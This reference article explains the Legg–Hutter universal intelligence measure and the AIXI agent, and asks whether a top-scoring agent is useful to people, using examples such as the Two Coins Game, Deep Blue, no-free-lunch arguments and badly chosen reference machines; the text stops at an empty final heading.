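# Universal Measures of Intelligence and Practical Usefulness to People

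## How universal measures of intelligence are defined

A universal measure of intelligence gives any agent, whether a person, a dog or a program, a single number for how well it achieves goals across all the environments that a computer could in principle simulate. The best-known measure comes from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The top score on it belongs to AIXI, a mathematical construction that Hutter introduced in 2000 and that no computer can run exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, 2026) places AIXI at the top of a scale that starts at human-level systems. Whether the highest-scoring agent could be of no use to anyone depends on what exactly the score adds up and on what "use" means.

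Legg and Hutter started from psychology, collecting experts' definitions of human intelligence and summarizing what they have in common in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They wanted a measure that would work for flies and chatbots as well as for people. IQ scores were unsuitable because they only compare a person with a group of other people.

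### Actions, observations and rewards

In each cycle, the agent sends an action to its environment, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with the Two Coins Game. Two 50-cent coins are tossed, and before they settle the player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will come up. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise, and then the game starts again. The player is the agent, and the system that tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. The guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the amount won, either a dollar or nothing, is the reward.

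With two fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess one head. But if each coin lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up in 81 per cent of tosses and one head in only 18 per cent, so an agent that keeps count will eventually switch to guessing two heads.

Formally, the agent is a policy, written π, that takes the whole history so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. The environment, μ, likewise gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent works internally. Legg and Hutter's examples include an algorithm that outputs the digits of the square root of e, and a human pushing buttons on a keyboard.

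An agent also needs a way to learn its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to a single goal, and stating it in words would require language, which would exclude animals such as dogs. Reward avoids both problems, much as treats do in animal training. Every agent has the same aim, to collect as much reward as it can, but what earns reward differs between environments.

An environment in this framework contains both a world and a goal. If the game with two coins pays the player for wrong guesses instead, the coins behave the same way but the environment is different. Guessing one head now wins half the time, and guessing none wins three times in four. The measure includes both versions, whether or not anybody would want to play them.

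### Total reward

Doing well over time can mean several things. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles, the quick agent has earned about 90 and the explorer 36. After 1,000 cycles, the explorer is ahead, with 936 to the quick agent's 900 or so.

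The usual way to settle such cases is discounting, which multiplies a reward *i* cycles ahead by γ to the power *i*, for some number γ below 1. Legg and Hutter decline to use it. It would leave γ as a free parameter, and any fixed γ imposes a horizon: at 0.95 an agent plans only about 20 cycles ahead, and for every horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. They admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. An agent's value in an environment is then simply the total reward that it can expect there:

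$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} := \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

The Two Coins Game breaks this rule because it pays up to a dollar a cycle forever. In a scaled version that obeys the rule, a correct guess in cycle *k* pays 2<sup>−k</sup> dollars, so the first cycle pays up to 50 cents, the second up to 25, and the total never exceeds a dollar. With fair coins, always guessing one head has a value of 0.5 in this version, and guessing at random has a value of one third.

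The scaling makes how much an agent gains from patience depend on the environment. With the 9-to-1 coins, always guessing two heads is worth 0.81. An agent that guesses one head for three rounds before it notices the bias gets only about 0.26, because seven eighths of the total reward is available in those rounds.

A cap on reward seems natural for a game but odd when the environment is the universe. Legg and Hutter reply that reward is an interpretation of the universe's state, not something the universe provides. In a more accurate framework, a separate goal system would interpret that state, and the cap would be a condition on the goal system. They include the goal system in the environment for convenience.

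### Which environments count, and how much

Legg and Hutter want the collection of environments to be as large as possible, but they include only those whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The excluded environments have no finite description, most have little structure for an agent to learn, and no computer could run a test in them. Environments with random outcomes can still qualify. The Two Coins Game does because the rule that each side comes up half the time is computable, even though a typical random run of coin tosses is not. They also argue that a computer could calculate the probabilities given by every law of standard physics.

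There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones because they consider it intelligent to prefer the simplest explanation that fits, a principle known as Occam's razor. For example, most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 will say that 10 comes next, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The measure should reward agents, on average, for preferring the simplest explanation.

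The definition measures success "on average", so it allows for an intelligent choice to turn out badly in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to $10 notes one after another, asks "Yes or No?", and hands over the note each time the player says yes. An intelligent player learns to say yes every time, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive, even though yes was the more intelligent choice.

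Simplicity needs a number as well. The Kolmogorov complexity *K* of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on a chosen universal Turing machine 𝒰, the reference machine, which is in effect a choice of programming language:

$$K(x) := \min_{p}\{\,l(p) : \mathcal{U}(p) = x\,\}$$

Here *l(p)* is the length of program *p*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long random string almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. Legg and Hutter number the computable environments and define an environment's complexity as the complexity of its number. This definition covers the whole environment, including parts that don't affect reward. An intricate environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does is therefore complex but trivially easy.

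Each environment then gets the weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, which halves with every additional bit of complexity. As an invented example, if the fair Two Coins Game had a complexity of 40 bits and the 9-to-1 version 50 bits, the fair game would count 1,024 times as much. A weighting like this is a universal prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines the term more broadly, as any assignment of positive weights to all the environments in the class whose sum is at most 1.

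The rest is a sum. Take the agent's value in each environment, multiply it by the environment's weight, and add up over the set *E* of all computable environments with capped reward:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

This is the Legg–Hutter score. No program can compute *K*, so people can only approximate the score. The ranking of agents can also change with the reference machine.

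Leike and Hutter use a discounted version of the formula, with scores from 0 to 1. They observe that no agent can reach either end, because one computable environment always gives full reward and another always gives none, whatever the agent does. Scoring very low is exactly as hard as scoring very high, since minimising reward is the same as maximising it with the reward scale reversed.

The steep weights also concentrate the score on simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) counts this as a defect, because almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in those of 100 bits or fewer. There are fewer than 2<sup>101</sup> programs of up to 100 bits, and infinitely many longer ones share the little weight that remains. Someone who accepts Occam's razor as a mark of intelligence would want the measure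 to behave this way, but it is less obviously a good way to choose a helper for complicated work.

### AIXI, the highest scorer

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the agent AIXI and an ordering of agents by intelligence, from which Legg and Hutter later derived the measure Υ. If an agent's environment were known, planning would only require working through the possible futures and choosing the best. AIXI is designed for an unknown environment, so it plans as if its environment were a Bayesian mixture of all computable environments, with the universal prior as its initial belief.

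The Two Coins Game illustrates the prediction half. Suppose the agent considers only two hypotheses from the infinite list, the fair game and the 9-to-1 game, with invented complexities of 40 and 50 bits. It then starts out treating the fair game as 1,024 times as likely. Each time two heads come up, that ratio shrinks by a factor of 3.24, because the biased coins produce two heads with probability 0.81 and the fair ones with probability 0.25. After five consecutive tosses of two heads, the fair game is still about 3 times as likely, and one head is still the better guess. After a sixth, the biased game is slightly more likely, and the agent switches to guessing two heads.

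Guesses have no influence on coins, so prediction does all the work there. Where actions have consequences the agent also has to plan. Hutter's formula for the action in cycle *k*, with *e* for an observation together with its reward and *m* for the last cycle that the agent considers, amounts to this:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\,\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

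The mixture, ξ, gives the probability of a sequence of observations and rewards in response to a sequence of actions. It is calculated by adding up 2<sup>−length</sup> over all the programs that would respond in that way. Programs that contradict the history so far contribute nothing. The sums cover every observation and reward the environment might return, and each "max" represents a later step at which the agent expects to choose the best action it can. AIXI considers every possible exchange up to cycle *m*, weighs each by its probability, and takes the first action of the best plan.

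AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration. If the Two Coins Game had a fourth option, to sit out a round and measure the coins, AIXI would take it if it expected to gain more in later rounds than it would lose by skipping that one. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI explores only as far as it expects the knowledge to bring reward, and stops once it is certain enough about its environment.

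That AIXI has the highest Legg–Hutter score takes about one line to prove. The expected reward of a policy in a mixture equals the weighted sum of its expected rewards in the component environments. Leike and Hutter therefore write the score as the value of the policy in the mixture,

$$\Upsilon_{\xi}(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w_{\nu} V^{\pi}_{\nu} = V^{\pi}_{\xi},$$

where *w* stands for the weights, and AIXI is by definition the policy that maximises the right-hand side. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the match as a pair of propositions: to have the maximal Legg–Hutter score, to be optimal for a Bayesian with this prior, and to be "balanced Pareto optimal" are one and the same property. The result holds only if AIXI and the score use the same prior.

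AIXI therefore achieves the highest weighted average reward, but not the highest reward in each environment, as Genewein and colleagues note. The two-hypothesis agent shows the difference. If the coins are biased 9 to 1, it guesses one head for at least six rounds, and by the time it switches, only a sixty-fourth of the money in the scaled game is left. An agent that always guesses two heads does much better in that case, but it gets only half its possible winnings in the fair game, which has 1,024 times the weight.

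Learning does not always close such gaps. Hutter gives the example of two environments in which the first action determines all future reward. In one, action 0 leads to heaven, with full reward forever, and action 1 leads to hell, with no reward. In the other, the outcomes are swapped. An agent that knew which environment it was in would choose correctly, but no single agent does well in both, however intelligent it is.

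Researchers have claimed that AIXI is optimal in stronger senses than maximizing the weighted average, but those claims have held up poorly. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter then proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that does nothing. For any policy and any rival that seems to dominate it, they construct an environment that gives full reward for the policy's action at the point where the two first differ, and no reward for the rival's. The class of all computable environments includes these constructed ones, so no policy dominates another.

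The other claim, which Legg and Hutter made in 2007, was that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent could. Leike and Hutter point out that the class of all computable environments is too broad for the theorem behind this claim. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that researchers also conjectured that AIXI would almost surely come to act optimally in any computable environment, but that this is false in general. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but may never learn to predict those of other actions.

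### What counts as useful

Hutter wrote that the goal of AI systems "should be to be useful to humans", but that, except in special cases, nobody knows in advance what goals an agent will have to serve or in what environment. An agent that can cope with any goal in any environment seems like the natural solution, and Legg and Hutter expected a high-scoring agent to have "many potential uses".

An agent's usefulness to particular people, however, is how much better they achieve what they want with the agent than without it, after its costs. Suppose a gambler faces the 9-to-1 coins and, on her own, would guess one head every time. She can expect 18 cents from the scaled game. With the help of an agent that knows the bias, she can expect 81 cents, so the agent is worth 63 cents to her, minus what it costs to run. If the coins are fair, even an agent that plays perfectly is worth nothing to her,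 because she would have guessed one head anyway. Whoever puts up the coins loses what she gains.

Υ contains neither the gambler nor the running costs, and a high scorer could lack usefulness in four ways.

An agent with a high score might still perform weakly in our world, because our world, together with somebody's purposes in it, is only one environment in an infinite sum. If the shortest program for that environment were 1,000 bits long, complete failure there could lower the agent's score by no more than 2<sup>−1000</sup>. The agent would also lose score in other environments, because it sees only a history, and whatever leads it astray in our world will also lead it astray in others that have looked the same up to then. Still, the combined weight of these environments may be small. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds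 may be the wrong measure for building systems useful in this one, and they grant that a more specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular benchmark.

An agent might also be very good at pursuing goals that are not ours. Hutter expected people to be the agent's environment and to dictate through the reward "what is good and what is wrong", but the formula does not require this. Υ counts reward regardless of what it stands for. An environment that rewards what somebody wants usually has a similar counterpart, perhaps a few bits more complex, that rewards the opposite, such as a version of the Two Coins Game that rewards wrong guesses.

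Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computing resources out of their definition. They say they do not care whether an agent owes its score to a clever algorithm or to an absurdly large table of precomputed answers. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, we would not call it more intelligent than the human because its brain was smaller. This is persuasive as a point about the word "intelligence", but a prospective user would still have to pay for the table, and no one can run AIXI, because it is uncomputable.

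The remaining possibility is that an agent works well in our world, pursues the goals people give it and costs almost nothing, but does only what nobody wants or everybody can already do. Perfect play against fair coins is one example, and the space of all computable tasks contains many others. Genewein and colleagues consider limiting the measure to tasks of "current and future human interest". They warn that a strict limit would invalidate many of the optimality guarantees that put AIXI at the top of the scale, though a softer, probabilistic preference for such tasks remains possible.

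## A chess computer that scores below a simple learner

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, has a very low Legg–Hutter score. Legg and Hutter rank it below a learning program so basic that it would lose to any child who knew the rules of chess, even though people wanted Deep Blue and hardly anybody would want the learner.

The learner keeps a table of the rewards that have followed each action after each observation. When an observation comes up again, it takes the action with the highest estimated next reward nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random. It never looks beyond the next reward. In the biased Two Coins Game this method is enough, because after some rounds the table shows that guessing two heads earns the highest reward on average. In chess it is nearly useless, because most positions never come up twice and the reward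 arrives only at the end of the game.

Deep Blue does extremely well in the chess environment and badly everywhere else, since it only plays chess. The learner finds some regularity in many environments, so its total score is higher. Legg and Hutter argue this informally, and overstate it when they claim the learner beats random play in "almost all" environments, because infinitely many environments give the same reward whatever the agent does. Those environments add the same amount to every agent's score, so they don't change the ranking.

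Learners with better memory and more foresight rank higher, and AIXI ranks highest. In one test environment, an agent earns 2<sup>−k</sup> in cycle *k* whenever its action differs from its previous one. The basic learner can't exploit this, but a version that remembers two cycles can. Another environment is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns 2<sup>−k−4</sup> in cycle *k*, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down right after a climb earns 2<sup>−k</sup>. An agent that always rests collects a sixteenth in total, while one that keeps climbing and sliding collects a third. A learner that adds up the next two rewards will climb.

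Legg and Hutter are unsure how high a human would score. Much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, so they suggest that a person may not score that high compared with some machine learning algorithms. This uncertainty matters more than Deep Blue's low score, because people get most of their help from other people.

IBM wanted a machine that could beat the world champion. Deep Blue did this, so it was very useful to IBM. The learner would have been useless for that purpose. Legg and Hutter object that if the rules of chess changed, Deep Blue would be useless without a lot of human intervention, whereas Kasparov would still be a formidable player. This is a fair point about intelligence, but the rules of chess rarely change, and IBM had engineers who could have adapted the machine if necessary.

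### How much perfect chess is worth

A chess environment has to contain the board, the rules and an opponent. Suppose a program of 300 bits, which is less than 40 bytes, could describe all of that, though the real program would probably be longer. The difference in score between perfect play and complete failure is then at most the environment's weight, 2<sup>−300</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>−91</sup>.

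A tiny advantage in another environment is enough for the learner to offset Deep Blue's lead in chess. If the learner earned just 0.01 more than Deep Blue in an environment with a complexity of 20 bits, its score would rise by about 10<sup>−8</sup>, roughly 10<sup>82</sup> times what perfect chess could add. Even a machine that played a million different 300-bit games perfectly, a breadth of skill that people would pay for, would gain at most 5 × 10<sup>−85</sup>.

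Because these amounts are not zero and the score is an exact sum, if two agents differ only in how well they play chess, the better player ranks higher. But agents almost never differ only in chess skill, and no practical estimate of the score could detect a difference in the 91st decimal place.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe tried to turn the definition into a practical test. In their slides on the attempt, *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), they write that the 256 environments with a complexity of 8 bits or less carry 0.996 of the weight. In the accompanying journal article (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010), they say that an environment with a complexity of one bit would appear half the time in a random sample, and that environments of up to 4 bits have about 95 per cent of the weight.

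These figures assume an encoding that gives half the weight to complexity 1, a quarter to complexity 2, and so on. Environments of complexity 8 or less then have 1 − 2<sup>−8</sup>, or 0.996, of the weight. But there are only eight such environments under this encoding, not 256, because no program on the reference machine may be the beginning of another, and these weights leave room for only one program of each length, such as 1, 01 and 001. The figure of 256 may come from the number of different eight-bit strings.

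No universal machine can keep up this pattern for all lengths, because it also needs programs for every other computable environment. One extra bit halves an environment's weight but nearly doubles the number of environments. The combined weight of all environments above *n* bits therefore falls much more slowly than the weight of any single environment. By a standard property of Kolmogorov complexity, it falls more slowly than any computable function that goes to zero. The 100-bit threshold in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* likewise depends on the choice of machine.

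The weaker claim that a lucky agent can outscore a more intelligent one holds on every machine. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, points out that a finite number of environments determine all but an arbitrarily small part of any agent's score. If an agent's first few actions happen to suit the environments with the most weight, where early rewards are often large, a more intelligent agent may be unable to catch up through good choices in difficult environments with little weight.

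Hernández-Orallo and Dowe compare two agents: one that solves every problem below 20 bits and none above, and one that does reasonably well on all problems. Under their encoding, the first scores about 0.999999 if it receives full reward for each environment it solves. The second scores 0.9 if it earns 0.9 in every environment. They find it unclear that the first is more intelligent, and someone with a 500-bit problem would certainly choose the second.

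### Why the weights cannot all be equal

Weighting all environments equally, which might seem fairer to a chess computer, is impossible when there are infinitely many of them. With a finite number, equal weights can give every agent the same score.

Consider an invented game with two turns. On each turn, an agent presses a left or right button and gets a reward of 0 or 1. An environment specifies the reward for each button on the first turn, and for each button on the second turn after each possible first press. That makes six entries, so there are 64 possible environments. Suppose the agent presses left and gets 1. This result fits 32 environments. In 16 of them, pressing left again earns 1, and in the other 16 it earns 0. The same is true of pressing right, so repeating what worked is no better than switching. Averaged over all 64 environments, every agent gets a total of 1 out of 2, whatever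 it learns.

This is a small case of the no free lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997 for optimisation algorithms. Averaged over all finite problems with equal weights, all algorithms perform equally well. Hibbard proved a version for agents in which the environments are finite machines that never return to an earlier state, and all machines with the same number of states have equal weight. Every agent then has the same score, the average of the possible rewards. The proof pairs machines that differ only in the reward for one action in one state. The agent behaves identically in both until it reaches that state, which happens at most once, so it has no earlier observations that distinguish the two machines when it chooses its action there.

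Hibbard argues that the physical universe satisfies the ban on repeated states because of the second law of thermodynamics. The more general problem with equal weights is that they make the past uninformative about the future. A useful measure has to favour environments in which agents can predict the future from the past, and he takes this to be the idea behind weighting by Kolmogorov complexity.

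Some critics have used the theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that it doesn't apply because their weights are not uniform. They accept that a more general theorem might limit how high computable agents can score, but they knew of none. Their reply succeeds, but it makes intelligence relative to a weighting, so Deep Blue's low rank reflects a decision to favour short programs.

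Hibbard questions the decision to give shorter programs more weight. Occam's razor, he argues, recommends short programs as explanations of observations, but the programs in the Legg–Hutter score are problems for the agent to solve. Longer programs pose harder problems, which arguably deserve more weight. Legg and Hutter want to reward the use of Occam's razor, which justifies some weighting toward simplicity, but not necessarily halving the weight with each added bit.

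Hibbard addresses this by setting a minimum and a maximum length for environment programs, which are written in an ordinary programming language. The minimum prevents a few tiny environments from dominating the score. The maximum makes the number of environments finite, so their weights no longer have to approach zero, and complex environments can count for more than simple ones.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe agree that a minimum would make the score depend less on the reference machine, but they see three drawbacks. It isn't clear how to choose the minimum. Without simple environments, the measure can't distinguish between agents of low intelligence. Agents also usually need longer to explore large environments before their results mean much. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention another option, described by Wallace, which is to use weights that decline very slowly but still add up to 1.

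Neither change would raise Deep Blue's score much. There are 2<sup>300</sup> strings of 300 bits. If each were an environment program and all had equal weight, chess would again receive 2<sup>−300</sup> of the total weight. In an ordinary programming language most strings are not valid programs, so chess would have a larger share, but it would still be one environment among an enormous number, and Deep Blue would fail in nearly all the others. A minimum length would shift weight from trivial puzzles to difficult ones, most of which nobody has ever wanted to solve. Weighting tasks by their relevance to people is a different proposal.

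### A nearly maximal agent that stops acting

Deep Blue shows that a useful agent can have a low score. For anyone choosing an agent by its score, it matters more whether a high score guarantees usefulness. Legg and Hutter infer that an agent with a very high score must perform well in most simple environments "and reasonably well in many complex ones also". The claim about complex environments is weaker than it sounds, because an agent can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score while doing nothing in almost all of them.

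The following derivation is this reference's own working, not a published result. Let *T<sub>n</sub>* be the total weight of all environments with a complexity above *n* bits:

$$T_n := \sum_{\mu \in E:\; K(\mu) > n} 2^{-K(\mu)}$$

The weights add up to at most 1, so *T<sub>n</sub>* shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Suppose an agent, π<sub>n</sub>, tracks each environment's posterior weight, which is AIXI's belief in that environment after the evidence so far. It acts exactly as AIXI does until the environments above *n* bits together have more than half of the posterior weight, then repeats one action forever.

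The agent loses reward only in histories in which it stops, because it is identical to AIXI until then. After it stops, it can lose at most 1, the cap on total reward. Its loss is therefore no greater than the probability that it stops, averaged over environments with their weights:

$$\Upsilon(\mathrm{AIXI}) - \Upsilon(\pi_n) \;\le\; \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, P_\mu(\pi_n \text{ stops})$$

The complex environments, those above *n* bits, have a total weight of *T<sub>n</sub>*, so they contribute at most *T<sub>n</sub>* to this sum. The environments of *n* bits or fewer contribute less than the complex ones, because the complex ones account for more than half of the weighted probability in every history that leads to a stop. The whole sum is therefore at most 2*T<sub>n</sub>*.

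With Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's encoding and *n* = 8, the loss would be at most 0.008, but π<sub>8</sub> would stop in every environment of 9 bits or more that evidence can distinguish from the simpler ones.

Evidence can't always reveal that an environment is complex. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment that looks simple unless the agent performs one particular sequence of *n* actions, which opens up a complicated part. An agent acting at random would miss that sequence with probability (2<sup>n</sup> − 1)/2<sup>n</sup>. There, π<sub>n</sub> might continue to act as AIXI forever. But an environment in which people want their accounts checked or their illnesses treated would show its complexity early and repeatedly.

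A finite program can do nearly the same thing. Leike and Hutter proved that computable policies come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. One such policy is a table of π<sub>n</sub>'s moves for the first *m* cycles, followed by the same action forever. Because total reward is capped, the most reward any policy can be expected to earn after cycle *m* shrinks to zero as *m* grows, and so does the extra loss from using the table. Such a table exists for every *m*, though nobody can work out its entries.

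The slow decline of *T<sub>n</sub>* is a weakness of this argument. Nobody can say how large *n* must be before the loss drops below a thousandth, and it might have to exceed the complexity of our world. In that case π<sub>n</sub> would not stop in our world, and it could both score high and be very helpful.

The proof works for any set of environments, not just the complex ones, and the loss is at most twice the set's weight. An agent could act as AIXI until it was more likely than not that it was dealing with people, and then stop. It would be no further use to anybody, but it would lose at most twice the combined weight of the environments that contain people. Nobody can calculate that weight either. If it is small, an agent can score very close to the maximum without being any help to people. A large weight would be the result of the reference machine used. Hibbard's limits on program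 length would penalise π<sub>n</sub>, because they can give complex environments as much weight as one likes. They would not penalise an agent that stops only among people, unless environments with people had a substantial share of the weight.

### AIXI after the same evidence

A defender of the measure can reply that AIXI keeps learning. Its belief in the chess environment starts at a weight of 2<sup>−300</sup>, but evidence can raise it quickly.

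Suppose the 300-bit environment has an opponent who picks at random among about 30 legal moves. Under a rival 40-bit hypothesis, the opponent picks at random among all 4,096 pairs of a starting square and a destination square. AIXI initially treats the rival as 2<sup>260</sup> (about 10<sup>78</sup>) times as likely. Each legal move by the opponent shrinks that ratio by a factor of about 137, because the move has a probability of 1 in 30 under the chess hypothesis and 1 in 4,096 under the rival. Chess becomes the more likely hypothesis after 37 of the opponent's moves, which can happen within one long game.

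AIXI can therefore be very good at chess even though chess contributes almost nothing to its score. The same holds for any complex environment whose observations keep contradicting the simple alternatives. AIXI may still never learn the effects of actions it doesn't try, and some choices of reference machine give it a prior that evidence doesn't correct. Within those limits, the reply is a good defence of AIXI.

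An agent with the maximal score can't throw away expected reward in any situation it might reach, however improbable, because even the smallest loss would lower the sum. An agent just below the maximum can do so in situations that have little weight. AIXI is not computable, so any agent that somebody builds will score below the maximum. The guarantee is therefore a weak defence of the score, because it won't apply to any of those agents.

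Genewein and colleagues suggest a fairer way to compare real systems with AIXI, a learning algorithm that starts with no data, whereas a trained language model has already learned from an enormous amount. They say AIXI should be compared with the model's architecture and training algorithm together, judged by average total reward over a lifetime of learning. A trained model should instead be compared with AIXI conditioned on the same training data. As the set of benchmarks broadens, AIXI with that data is guaranteed to eventually overtake any more specialised system.

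A comparison between AIXI and Deep Blue should also account for what Deep Blue's engineers knew. They had the rules of chess and centuries of recorded games, and they built some of that knowledge into the machine. AIXI without any data would probably lose its first game to Deep Blue, because it would not yet know that it was playing chess. If AIXI first observed the rules and a library of games, it would assign most of its posterior weight to chess and closely related environments, and no other agent could expect more reward under those beliefs.

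Conditioning on data also separates AIXI from the agents that stop. Before any data, their scores are almost identical. If both then receive a language model's training text, AIXI uses it to plan, while the agent that stops among people concludes that people are present and does nothing more. A score based on these updated beliefs would be high for AIXI and low for the agent that stops. It would also measure usefulness better, because it would give most of its weight to environments that resemble the one people live in.

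Such a score would depend on which data somebody chose, and text alone would be incomplete because it contains no rewards from which to learn a goal. After reading a whole library's descriptions of what people do and say they want, AIXI would know a great deal about the human world, but it would still have to rely mostly on its prior to guess which actions will earn it reward.

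## AIXI with a badly chosen reference machine

AIXI's prior depends on the reference machine, which the definition of the Legg–Hutter score leaves open. In most of algorithmic information theory, the choice hardly matters. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs through an interpreter, so the complexity of an object changes by no more than the length of the interpreter. But Leike and Hutter proved that on some reference machines, AIXI has the highest possible score and yet repeats one pointless action for as long as it expects a little reward from that action.

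### A machine on which every policy is optimal

Leike and Hutter's simpler construction is for an agent that has a fixed lifetime of *m* cycles and ignores any later reward. They alter an ordinary machine so that every program must begin with a key containing one symbol for each cycle. The altered machine uses the key to scramble the agent's actions before the rest of the program receives them. If there are two possible actions, 0 and 1, a 1 in the key flips the action and a 0 leaves it alone.

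The Two Coins Game has three possible guesses, so a key symbol would add 0, 1 or 2 to the guess, wrapping around to 0 after 2. All keys have equal weight, so an agent that guesses one head expects the game to treat this as zero, one or two heads with probability one third each. With fair coins, it expects to win a third of the time whatever it guesses. Experience doesn't help, because each key symbol applies to only one cycle and gives no information about the next.

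Every policy has the same expected reward on this machine, so every policy is optimal, and AIXI's actions depend only on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call this the indifference prior. They concede that the machine is unnatural, since even its shortest program is longer than *m* bits. The theorem also no longer applies if the agent lives longer than the key.

### A prior that punishes deviation

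The dogmatic prior doesn't need a fixed lifetime, and it works for any computable policy π, however silly. Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary universal mixture, ξ, and define one additional environment, ν. While the agent's actions match π, ν produces the same observations and rewards as ξ, with the same probabilities. After the first action that doesn't match, ν pays zero forever. They then mix the two:

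$$\xi' := \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has some weight, and the weights add up to less than 1, so ξ′ comes from a universal prior.

With ε = 0.1, the weights are 0.5 and 0.05. AIXI therefore initially assigns probability 1/(1 + ε), or about 0.91, to the hypothesis that deviating from π will bring punishment, and about 0.09 to the ordinary mixture. As long as it follows π, both hypotheses give every observation the same probability, so no observation can change these beliefs. Each observation multiplies the odds by 1, whereas each toss of two heads in the earlier coin example shifted them by a factor of 3.24.

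Leike and Hutter scale expected future reward so that 1 is the maximum. An agent that deviates gets nothing with probability 0.91 and at most 1 with probability 0.09, so deviating is worth at most 0.09. Following π is worth the same under both hypotheses. For any history *h* in which AIXI has followed π so far and still expects more than ε from it,

$$V(\text{follow } \pi) \;\ge\; V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) \;>\; \varepsilon \;>\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \;\ge\; V(\text{deviate})$$

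and AIXI keeps to the policy.

Suppose π always guesses "no heads" in the Two Coins Game. With fair coins, this wins a quarter of the time. AIXI learns from watching the coins that one head comes up half the time, but it expects only about 0.045 (0.09 × 0.5) from guessing one head. It therefore guesses no heads forever and earns half of what it could. Its only mistake is about what would happen if it changed its guess, and it never discovers the mistake because it never changes its guess.

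With the 9-to-1 coins, only one toss in a hundred gives no heads. Once AIXI has learned this, it expects 0.01 from its policy and about 0.09 × 0.81, or 0.074, from guessing two heads, so it switches. Its first win then permanently refutes the belief in punishment. People who control the reward could get a dogmatic AIXI to give up its policy in the same way, by giving it almost no reward until it does. But ε can be arbitrarily small. If it were a millionth, an occasional accidental reward might be enough to keep AIXI on the policy.

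Giving AIXI a library to read would not help either, because the punishing environment ν predicts the library's contents just as well as the ordinary mixture does. Seeing another player win with a different guess is no evidence about what happens when AIXI itself deviates. Overriding AIXI's controls to force it to deviate once would refute ν. However, the theorem covers every computable policy, including one that matches all the actions of a given training course and only then turns pointless, so no fixed course of training is enough for every prior that AIXI might have. This limits a claim in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that AIXI will score high on any reference machine if it can first train on samples.

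The problem also occurs in simple tasks. If an agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing. On a row of slot machines, AIXI can get stuck on any machine that pays something. Leike and Hutter note two exceptions. An agent that cares only about the next reward will predict sequences well, because possible future losses don't affect its choices. An agent whose planning horizon keeps growing will come to act optimally in a class of environments where it can always return to where it was.

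### What happens to the score

AIXI with a dogmatic prior gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. On an ordinary reference machine, its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum, because a dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets almost no reward.

An ordinary AIXI can also score badly if the reference machine used for scoring is chosen to penalize it. Leike and Hutter use a version of Hutter's heaven and hell in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. If the score gives this environment 0.999 of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999. For any computable policy, there is a reference machine that brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum, so even a policy of doing nothing can be rated almost maximally intelligent. Pareto optimality doesn't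 provide a standard that avoids this dependence on the machine, because every policy is Pareto optimal.

These results give a more direct answer to the question about usefulness than the agents that stop acting among people, which only came close to the maximum. A dogmatic AIXI that does nothing has the maximal score and helps nobody. It still earns the highest expected reward under its own prior, which is all that AIXI is guaranteed to do. A defender of the measure can say that the fault lies with the reference machine, which nobody would use to measure intelligence. That defence requires some way of telling good reference machines from bad ones.

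### Why prediction is safer

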